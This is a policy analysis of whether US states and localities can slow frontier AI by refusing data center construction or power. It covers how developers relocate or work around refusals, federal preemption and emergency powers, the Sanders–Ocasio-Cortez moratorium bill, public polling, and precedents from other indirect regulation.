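None of these sites is in California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI safety laws. If Congress preempted those laws, these states would have few of the largest AI sites to refuse. New York had 148 data centers operating in February 2026 but only six planned, while Virginia had 287 planned and Texas 170, according to Pew Research Center's *Top states data centers*. Illinois has more projects it could refuse, with 123 planned, but these counts include many small sites unrelated to frontier AI.

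A refusal by Texas could have the largest effect. In the September records, five Texas projects account for about 4.4 of the 22.4 gigawatts that developers still planned to add at all the tracked sites, or nearly a fifth. Texas also has about 15% of existing US capacity across all types of data centers, second to Virginia's 24%, according to the research firm DC Byte, cited in TechRepublic's *Why Texas is Dominating as a Site for AI Factories*.

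### Another state

Developers already move planned computing capacity between sites. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had intended to expand its Abilene campus to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. OpenAI's alternatives included other campuses under way in Texas, New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin.

A large AI data center takes about two years to build after crews start clearing the land, but some have gone faster. Abilene's first building opened after 16 months, and xAI had the first computers at Colossus 2 running in under eight months, partly because it started with an existing building.

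A refused developer loses the time it has already spent on land, permits and grid studies, plus any extra wait for power in the new state. The two years needed to build the new site don't add to the delay, since the original site would have taken about as long. The developer might lose only a few months if it has a second site with a power connection on the way, but it could lose two years or more if it has to file a new grid request.

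Other states are often eager to take the project. Axios' *The best and worst states for AI data centers* (2026) puts Texas and Maine at opposite ends of the scale and counts 157 data centers under construction in Texas. Texas can also add capacity quickly. Its hyperscale data centers, which serve the largest cloud and AI companies, grew 71% in capacity in a year, compared with 36% worldwide, according to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets*.

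Even within a state, resistance may not last. Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium in July. By November it had one of the two largest data center campuses under construction in the country, the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard project, according to Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States*.

The supply of electricity limits this kind of leakage. In an older analysis, the think tank IFP called power availability the main technological barrier to building AI data centers in the United States specifically, since chip shortages affect every country. Developers have many alternatives if one state refuses, but if Texas, Ohio and Virginia all refused at once, developers would compete for grid connections in the remaining states and more of them would have to wait.

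### Another country

OpenAI also plans to use a site in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. Crews began clearing the land in June 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that the site will reach one gigawatt in January 2028, about two and a half years later. A site of that size takes roughly as long in the United States. A similar data center elsewhere in the Emirates has fallen more than a year behind schedule, so the estimate may be optimistic.

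Building in the Emirates requires federal export licenses for the most advanced chips, and the developer has to protect its model weights in a country where it has less legal protection. If Texas refuses a project, these are good reasons to choose Ohio over Abu Dhabi. A foreign site would matter more if many states refused together or if the federal government restricted construction.

### On-site power

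A developer that generates its own electricity can avoid waiting for new transmission lines and, in many states, can also avoid the utility commission. Abilene runs on both grid power and on-site gas turbines. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio was due to get two gas plants in late 2026. Epoch AI lists the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy as an energy supplier for the New Mexico campus.

On-site power changes which officials have to approve a project, but it rarely avoids state approval. A gas plant still needs an air permit, and Ohio's Power Siting Board reviewed the Prometheus plants. The county can also still refuse the data center itself. A developer near a state border can choose between two states' rules. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, for example, but xAI put its turbines in Mississippi.

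How long it takes to set up on-site power depends on the equipment. xAI installed 27 turbines within about five months, at a site where the state had told it no permit was needed. A developer that has to join the waiting list for large turbines could wait years. If the local grid has spare capacity, on-site power may be slower than connecting to the grid.

Utility-owned plants leave the state with more control. Fortune (2026) reported in March that further gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus still needed approval from Louisiana's utility commission. If the commission refused, Meta could try to build private plants there, but it would be starting late.

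### Several sites, or the ones that already exist

A developer that can't get two gigawatts in one place might train a model at two sites with one gigawatt each. The sites would have to repeatedly exchange changes to the model's weights during training to keep their copies the same. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. Epoch AI lists Fairwater Wisconsin as part of Microsoft's AI WAN, a network that connects the company's AI campuses.

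A rough calculation shows that distance isn't a serious obstacle to training one model across several sites. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each site sends two bytes per weight after every training step. That is 16 terabits, which takes 0.8 seconds to send over a link carrying 20 terabits a second. If a step takes 10 seconds, the exchange adds at most 8% to the training time, and less if the sites start sending before they finish computing. A thousand kilometers of fiber adds about 0.005 seconds each way.

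Splitting a training run across several sites helps a developer get around one state's refusal, but each site needs its own land and power. It is also a clumsy way to stay under a size limit. New York's order, for example, covers any site of 50 megawatts or more, so a developer would need more than 20 smaller sites to assemble one gigawatt there.

Existing data centers are a faster alternative, because a halt on construction doesn't affect them. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2 data center has computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies used in 2023. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, the site could complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state safety laws, in about two days. A training run 100 times larger would take about six and a half months.

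Moving a training run to existing computers is quick but displaces other work, such as research experiments or answering users' requests. Developers can also rent computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Colossus 2 even though a competitor owns it.

### More computing from each megawatt

A state that limits power doesn't limit computing to the same extent, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The table shows computing capacity per unit of IT power, calculated from Epoch AI's site records.

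| Site | Main chips | H100 equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's space in an Atlanta data center | Nvidia H100 | About 660 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia Blackwell | About 1,210 |
| Hyperion, as planned | Nvidia Rubin | About 2,540 |

A developer that replaced H100s with Rubin chips could get nearly four times as much computing from the same power supply. The building might need new cooling and would be out of use during the work, but the upgrade normally wouldn't require another grid connection. Existing data centers could therefore keep adding computing capacity every few years even if a state banned new ones under a moratorium.

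Training methods improve as well. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the same computers can do work after a year that would previously have taken 2.8 times as many. The estimate is uncertain, and the current rate may be higher because AI systems now do part of the research.

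### What one state's refusal would cost the industry

Suppose 15% of the computing capacity that developers plan to add nationally in a year is planned for one state. If the state refuses all of that capacity and 70% of it moves elsewhere without delay, the loss is 30% of 15%, or 4.5% of the year's planned additions.

The effect on total capacity is smaller. According to the September records, the tracked sites had 13.3 gigawatts of capacity, and developers planned to add about 14.6 over the following year. If those sites represent the country, the refusal removes 0.66 gigawatts, leaving total capacity at the end of that year 2.4% below what developers had planned. If better training methods make computers 2.8 times as productive each year, about eight days of improvement would make up for that.

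The calculation assumes that all capacity is equally useful and that research continues at the same pace with slightly fewer computers. It ignores better chips, which would shorten the time further. The other assumptions are easy to vary:

| Assumption | Share of the year's additions missing | Efficiency progress needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 4.5% | 8 days |
| Training efficiency only doubles in a year | 4.5% | 13 days |
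| Projects that move arrive six months late | 9.8% | 18 days |
| Nothing moves | 15% | 29 days |
| States with 30% of additions refuse, and 40% of that moves | 18% | 35 days |
| A state with 1% of additions refuses, and 70% of that moves | 0.3% | Less than a day |
| Every state refuses and nothing moves | 100% | 260 days |

If the state in the original case kept refusing for many years, the shortfall would approach 4.5% of total capacity, or about 16 days of progress. The figure in the last row is probably too low, because researchers who lost half their expected computers would run fewer experiments and improve their methods more slowly.

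The table suggests that coordination among states matters more than how strict any one state is. A single state with a typical share can barely slow the industry, even if none of the projects it refuses move elsewhere. Several large states acting together would slow it more than their combined share implies, because each additional refusal also leaves developers with fewer places to build.

### A delay at one developer's main site

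The same refusal can hurt one company much more than the industry. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* describes the Louisiana campus as Meta's next flagship AI site. Satellite images from September 2026 show three finished buildings with cooling nearly installed, but no computers are running. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 1,117 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 a year later. It ties both dates to the utility's new gas plants. In September it had expected the first phase in January 2028.

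Suppose Louisiana's commission had taken a year longer to approve those plants, and the whole schedule had slipped by a year. At the end of 2028, Meta would have the equivalent of about 1.0 million H100s at Prometheus and Hyperion together, instead of 3.9 million. At the end of 2029, it would have 3.9 million instead of 6.3 million. On the assumptions used above, Meta would need more than a year of progress in training methods to make up the 2028 gap and about 170 days to make up the 2029 gap.

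These figures overstate the harm, since Meta has other data centers and could rent more. But a year's delay still matters, because the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a data center that would have been the largest if it had opened on time would, if it opened a year late, have less than a third of the capacity of the largest one by then.

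Delaying one developer doesn't delay its competitors. If the leading company lost a year and its closest competitor was three months behind, the most capable models would arrive about three months late, from that competitor. If the delayed company wasn't in the lead, those models might not be late at all. A state can therefore strongly influence which company develops frontier AI while having little effect on when it is developed.

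Even a delay at a leading developer may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities if its research continues. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed at the end of November that the company was delaying the training of its next model. The delay covers six weeks of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

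The same group's model gives much larger effects for a rule covering every new AI model. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is limited because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

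A state's refusal removes computers, possibly for years, whereas Anthropic can use its computers for other research during its six-week delay. The two-to-three-day figure therefore can't be used to forecast the effect of a state pause, but it does show that delaying one training run by six weeks can slow AI progress by much less than six weeks.

### Federal land and military bases

The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress the power to make rules for federal land, which the Supreme Court described as "without limitations" in *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976). The federal government can therefore offer a developer a site that doesn't need a county board's approval.

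Private companies on federal land still have to follow some state law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that California could require a permit from a company mining limestone in a national forest. The Court assumed that federal law displaced state land-use planning there, but held that the state could still impose environmental conditions. On the same reasoning, a state probably couldn't use zoning to keep a data center off federal land, but it could limit its noise or pollution.

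A state has less power over a federal enclave, which is land where it has given up its jurisdiction, such as many older military bases. State laws passed after the transfer generally don't apply there unless Congress allows it. But Congress has required federal facilities to comply with state air pollution rules, including permit requirements.

President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to make suitable land available for data centers. The Energy Department chose four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had earlier set a goal of having data centers running on its land by the end of 2027. The Air Force offered land at five bases that autumn. But none of the sites in the first table is on federal land. Developers have found private land easy enough to get.

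A private tenant on a federal site would normally still buy electricity from the local utility on terms set by the state commission. Oak Ridge is an exception because its region's power comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that state commissions don't regulate. The TVA also supplies Memphis, so Tennessee already has less control over the electricity for Colossus 2 than most states would have.

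### Emergency and defense powers

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary respond to an emergency, including a sudden rise in demand, by ordering "temporary connections of facilities" and the generation or delivery of power. Orders that conflict with environmental law last up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew them.

The administration has used this power mainly to keep old power plants open. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, it ordered the plant to keep running, and it then renewed the order repeatedly. Michigan challenged this in court. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department also authorized grid operators, including ERCOT, to call on backup generators at data centers.

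The secretary could try to use section 202(c) to connect a data center that a state had refused. The section's reference to delivery gives some support for this use. But connecting a new customer would make a shortage worse, and a temporary order is a poor basis for a building meant to last decades. The section also doesn't let the secretary override zoning.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defense contracts first and allocate scarce goods. The government could use it to give an AI developer priority for gas turbines or transformers, which would shorten the wait for on-site power. Presidents have used the Act in related ways:

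- **Gas supplies.** In January 2001, President Clinton used the Act to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to Pacific Gas & Electric, which was running out of money during California's energy crisis.
- **Meatpacking.** In April 2020, President Trump invoked it to keep meat plants open after local health officials had closed some. A federal appeals court later found that the government had encouraged Tyson Foods to stay open but had never required it to.
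- **AI reporting.** In October 2023, President Biden used it to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in 2025.

None of these uses gave a company permission to build where a state or county had forbidden it. The Act has many provisions on contracts and supplies but none on zoning or retail electricity service. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorized it. A president who tried to override a state's siting decision under a general claim of national security would face the same problem.

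The administration can also put financial pressure on a state. The December 2025 executive order includes instructions on withholding funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Center for American Progress pointed out that these instructions do not exempt data center laws, according to The Regulatory Review.

### What Congress could add

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by creating a federal permit for data centers, as it has for natural gas projects. A company with a FERC certificate for an interstate pipeline can take the land it needs by eminent domain if it pays the owner. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this includes land owned by a state. A 2005 law gave FERC exclusive authority over terminals that import or export liquefied natural gas.

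Even these laws left states with ways to refuse. FERC approved the Constitution Pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York in 2014, but the Clean Water Act also required a certificate from New York. The state denied it in 2016, a federal appeals court upheld the denial, and the company dropped the project in 2020. If Congress created a federal permit for data centers but left state water and air permits in place, a state could use its own permits to resist.

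Congress can also take a long time to make an override work. In 2005 it let FERC approve certain transmission lines if a state withheld approval for more than a year. Four years later, a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover lines a state had rejected. Congress amended it in 2021 to cover them, but by 2025 no developer had built a line under the law.

The Constitution limits how Congress can override a state's refusal. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't make local officials carry out a federal program, so it couldn't order a county to issue a building permit. Congress could instead give the developer a federal right to build without a permit. The data center would also need electricity, so Congress would probably have to require the local utility to serve it. That would take over part of the retail regulation that the Federal Power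 Act has left to the states since 1935.

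## Is this a legitimate and well-aimed way to govern AI?

States and towns have good reason to restrict data centers because of their effects on neighbors and the grid. Restricting them to make AI safer is harder to justify, because limits on electricity or construction affect dangerous and harmless models alike, and most people who support the limits are thinking about water and electricity bills. Supporters of the safety approach argue that states could use their control over construction to bargain for a federal safety law, but so far the pressure has mainly produced legislative bills about who pays for electricity.

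### The case for using construction

Data centers impose real costs on the places that host them. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) doubts that pauses solve much, but it rejects the claim that pauses are popular because of Chinese propaganda, since residents have genuine concerns about electricity rates, water and the environment. When voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, they were making decisions about their own land and power lines, which is an ordinary job of local government.

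There may also be no other public check. If Congress replaced state safety laws with only weak duties, land and electricity would be almost the only things a state could still refuse an AI developer. Justice Blackmun raised a similar concern in 1983, warning that ignoring nuclear dangers would leave the choice of a reactor to the utility that wanted to build it.

The AI Now Institute gives another reason to treat data centers and AI models together. It argues that AI systems increase the power of bosses and landlords over workers and tenants, and that the data center boom spreads those systems faster. On that view, a state that makes a data center quiet and cheap for utilities to serve has addressed only part of the harm.

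In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier object that local limits on data centers affect people far beyond the towns that adopt them. They write that "pausing data centers is pausing AI," and they think a pause "rations progress through politics" without giving safety work more time. Their objection has some democratic force, since people in other states who would benefit from AI have no vote in a county's decision. But the county controls only its own land, and the developer can usually build elsewhere. The objection is much stronger against a national halt, although Americans affected by one would at least be represented in Congress.

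### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version with nine co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack of computers. It also covers sites of any size that develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The ban on upgrades would keep developers from getting around the halt by putting newer chips into existing buildings.

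The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met certain conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release, which goes well beyond what California, New York or Illinois requires. They would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. The United States would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers or large-scale AI work to countries without comparable laws.

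The bill's findings are mostly warnings about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Congress can state this safety purpose openly because preemption does not apply to its own laws. The bill's reporting rules focus less on AI. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, noise, wages and subsidies, among other subjects, but not on the models inside.

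Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the group Public Knowledge, calls the bill "a progressive policy grab bag" in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Its long list of conditions for ending the moratorium is a weakness in a bargaining document. If Congress passed a strict AI safety law but did nothing about union jobs, the moratorium would stay in force. However, a later Congress could repeal it by ordinary legislation, so the conditions amount to an opening demand.

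### Who would accept the trade?

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* explains the appeal of the bargain. People who oppose a local data center would get an immediate pause, and advocates of AI safety, labor rights and child welfare would get leverage over the law that would end the pause. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), which supports a moratorium, calls it "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control.

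The threat of a halt might also make milder rules look attractive to the industry. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the pro-safeguards group Public First Action, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "plan B is Bernie at the moment" if the White House's bet on very limited AI regulation fails.

Congress has so far responded to anger about data centers with proposals about electricity. In July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee was preparing to vote on data center energy bills, and a moratorium was not under consideration (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). In September, Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that AI companies were responsible for making their products safe. The House had scheduled a vote that same week on who pays for data centers' power (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). One electricity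 bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, stalled in the Senate, although President Trump said he would have signed it (Newsweek, 2026, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*).

The midterms may have increased what AI companies must concede to get data centers built. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, urged his party in November to pass a data center moratorium before it lost its majority. But other supporters of a pause have not asked for any AI safety measures. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called for a statewide moratorium in August after visiting the site of a planned OpenAI data center. Newsweek reports that he would lift it for projects that don't raise bills, don't pollute and don't involve secret or overly generous deals. OpenAI could meet those conditions without changing how it tests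 its models.

The people who can block construction therefore want different things from those who hope to trade that power for a federal AI safety law. A county that objects to a data center's noise has no reason to accept it just because Congress has passed such a law. A developer would also gain less from supporting the law if the county could still refuse the site afterward, as the Sanders bill would require.

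A state could halt data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. California set a similar condition about waste in its nuclear moratorium. Congress did pass a waste law in 1982, though probably for other reasons, and the moratorium is still in force. *Resolved*, a debate guide, warns that a pause that depends on an unmet condition "can last a very long time".

For the bargain to work, the state would also have to say what it wants in return. In *Pacific Gas*, Justice White rejected the argument that a state may ban reactors until the federal government satisfies the state's safety concerns. If Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government in the same way, a state that openly demanded better AI rules would be making the argument White rejected.

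### What opponents of data centers worry about

In a March 2026 survey, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In April, Gallup asked people to explain their view in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth cited local quality of life, and a similar share cited costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

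Changes over time suggest the same thing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between March and August, while expectations about AI and views on regulating it hardly moved, so growing fear of AI probably doesn't explain the increase. Mike Greenfield, whose firm Embold Research also polls on the subject, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs".

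Some evidence, however, suggests that opposition to data centers is connected to attitudes toward AI. *Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) found a link between the two in a June poll. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* gave people five factors, including AI development, and close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. But people readily agree that they have considered whatever a survey lists. When the project asked an open question, opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment".

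Only 8% of opponents live near a data center, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026), so most of them can't be reacting to noise they hear at home. But they aren't necessarily worried about AI. They could object to higher electricity prices, which affect whole regions, or to a drained well even further away that they heard about in the news.

A politician who restricts data centers to make AI safer can therefore claim public support for the restriction, but not for the safety reason behind it. The two groups might also soon disagree, because many opponents would be satisfied if data centers paid their full costs and used little water.

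### Stated reasons and real ones

Critics already suspect that concern about the grid is a cover. An opinion piece in the Jewish World Review summarizes the reasoning behind data center bills as "If you can't stop the models directly, stop the power." The Sanders bill explicitly takes that approach. New York's pause and Maine's vetoed bill do not, since both were justified by concerns about electricity and the environment that their supporters seem to have held sincerely.

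If a state did cite the grid to justify a pause motivated by fear of AI, it would weaken public control. Voters could not judge whether the policy worked, because the official study would measure electricity demand, not AI risk. A court would likewise review evidence about power lines. Once the utility had built enough lines, the state would have to let construction resume, however dangerous the models had become, or find another excuse.

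In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court wrote that federal agencies must give honest reasons for their decisions, so that those reasons "can be scrutinized by courts and the interested public". The commerce secretary had said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that he had decided on the question first and then looked for an agency to request it. The Court rejected his explanation as contrived. Legislatures have much more freedom, and how closely courts examine a state agency's reasons depends on state law.

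The best reply is that mixed motives are normal. A legislator may worry about both the grid and AI, and worrying about AI doesn't make the grid problem less real. A fair test is whether the state would adopt the same rule if AI models were harmless. If not, the state is misleading the public about its reasons. If so, the stated reason is honest, but any effect on AI safety is a side effect that the rule wasn't designed to achieve.

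The legal risk to a state of admitting the second motive depends on what Congress does. Today, a legislature that cites AI risk in a statute mainly faces a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a federal law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act or the cell tower rules, citing AI risk would probably defeat a halt that could have survived if the state had given only grid reasons. It would matter less under the FRONTIER Act.

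Congress could avoid rewarding states for hiding their motives by writing a preemption clause that ignores motive. Following Justice Blackmun's approach, the clause could let states decide whether a data center gets built but not how a developer tests its models. States could then be open about their reasons, though they might also refuse more projects.

### Boards without AI expertise

A planning commission like the one in Howell Township, Michigan, can judge a data center's effects on traffic, noise and wells, but it has no way to find out whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid. The applicant may not even be the company that will train the model. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a Howell Township commission meeting about a data center reportedly meant for Meta, when the usual audience is about three. More than a hundred spoke, and Understanding AI reports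 that almost two-thirds of them mentioned water.

A state could answer that the board doesn't need its own expertise in AI. The legislature could set a simple size limit, or a state office with AI specialists could advise the board, much as states sent experts to federal reactor hearings. This answer works for a flat ban, which requires no judgment about AI. It works less well for choosing between projects, because specialists' advice about models would bring the decision close to the safety regulation that Congress had preempted.

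### Megawatts and danger

A megawatt limit caps how much electricity a building uses, but the danger of a model depends on what it can do, who can use it and how well its developer controls it. Electricity use is related to those things only because training a very capable model takes a lot of computing.

The connection is loose even at the threshold that states already use, 10^26 operations. The table shows how long a data center at two common size limits would take to reach it. The times are based, as before, on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, with all the power going to the computers. Cooling and other overhead would lengthen the times by 20 to 50%.

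| Size limit | With Nvidia H100 chips | With newer Nvidia Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 219 days | 57 days |
| 50 MW | 88 days | 23 days |

A site just under New York's 50-megawatt limit could therefore train a model covered by the state's safety law in about a month, while a much larger site might only store photographs, process bank payments and stream films. AI made up about a quarter of all data center work in 2025, according to Asterisk.

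Exemptions only partly protect hospitals from limits on data center construction. New York exempts sites used mainly for medical care, but a hospital often keeps its records with a cloud company whose building also serves retailers and banks. A construction limit would leave those records available but make new capacity scarcer, and a frontier developer can usually outbid a hospital for what remains.

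Lawmakers can target frontier AI more precisely by raising the threshold. Few customers other than AI companies need 500 megawatts in one place, and the largest training runs now use far more than 10^26 operations. The rack and cooling tests in the Sanders bill also help, although Purser notes that ordinary cloud and business sites can meet them. None of these measures distinguishes training from answering users' questions, or a careful developer from a reckless one. A state could draw those distinctions with a rule about the model, but a preemption law would most likely displace such a rule.

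### Where the work goes instead

Restrictions can move a data center to a place that protects its residents less. The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoria, warns that a city or county moratorium may push development into a neighboring area with weaker rules, and it recommends statewide or regional moratoria for that reason. A statewide moratorium can also push development into another state, and the institute supports a national moratorium as well.

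Moving a data center to another state is less worrying than moving it abroad. California's safety law already applies to developers whose largest data centers are elsewhere. If Congress preempted that law, no state would be supervising the model's safety, so a developer would not escape state safety oversight by moving. A move abroad might give foreign governments or thieves easier access to the model's weights.

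Restrictions on grid connections can also lead to dirtier power. The Stratos project in Box Elder County, Utah, plans to generate all its electricity by burning gas around the clock, supplied by a pipeline on its land. Alex Pfeiffer, a former Trump aide, praises the plan to stay off the grid in the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026) because it won't raise anyone's bill. To avoid dirtier power, a state needs air rules strict enough to make the grid or cleaner on-site power the better choice.

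### Disagreement among AI safety advocates

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk disagree about this tactic. Andy Masley, a writer who shares that worry and has spent much of his time correcting false claims about data centers' water use, thinks the backlash against data centers is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he is not very confident. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. That figure must depend heavily on the state, but Masley argues more broadly that limits mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users. Frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local refusal that has affected one.

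He also worries that data center bans could compete with model regulation for public attention. Voters may see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate models. Once a politician has passed a moratorium, a bill on frontier models could look like an unnecessary second AI law.

Shakeel Hashim is more willing to work with the movement. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, he calls safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI and criticizes the Sanders bill for never defining "safe". Environmental and labor groups are larger, so he expects them to win when goals conflict. But he thinks the current Congress is unlikely to pass strong rules designed by experts, and that populism may be the only way to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda.

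The partners have already clashed. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". In a North Carolina primary, a political committee led by Carson supported Rep. Valerie Foushee against a challenger endorsed by Sanders. But in March, about 200 people protested in San Francisco to ask AI companies to agree to a conditional pause, and the organizers welcomed Sanders's support.

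A reader's reply to Purser's article makes the best case for campaigning with opponents of data centers. The reader argues that people worried about jobs and the environment may listen to warnings about AI's wider risks if a bill takes their concerns seriously. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a moratorium would make any model safer.

### How other indirect rules turned out

New York banned fracking in 2014. The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* argues that the ban made the state poorer and more dependent on its neighbors, and that the data center pause could repeat the mistake. The ban kept wells out, which many residents wanted, but it did little to reduce gas use because New Yorkers kept burning gas from Pennsylvania. Similarly, a data center ban would probably protect a town's water much better than it would limit AI.

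Texas used building and staffing rules against abortion clinics in 2013. The state said the rules protected patients' health. By the time the Supreme Court struck them down in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), finding little or no health benefit, the number of clinics had fallen from about 40 to about 20. Rules whose official reason is doubtful can evidently have large effects before a court rejects them. Similar rules may have less effect on AI, because a data center, unlike a clinic, can serve people from another state.

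Indirect regulation can also be open about its purpose. In 1984 Congress decided to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. It said it wanted fewer young people to die in car crashes, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Every state had complied by 1988. Unlike that law, a single state's limit on megawatts doesn't reach the whole country or name the behavior the state wants to change.

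The deepwater drilling pause of 2010 is the most encouraging precedent for a moratorium. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the Interior Department ordered a six-month pause in deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order, but the department issued a new one and lifted the pause slightly early, in October. During the pause, it wrote new safety rules for wells and rigs. The pause was useful because the same department could stop the drilling and regulate its safety. A state under a federal preemption law might still be able to stop a data center, but it could not use the time to write safety rules for AI models.
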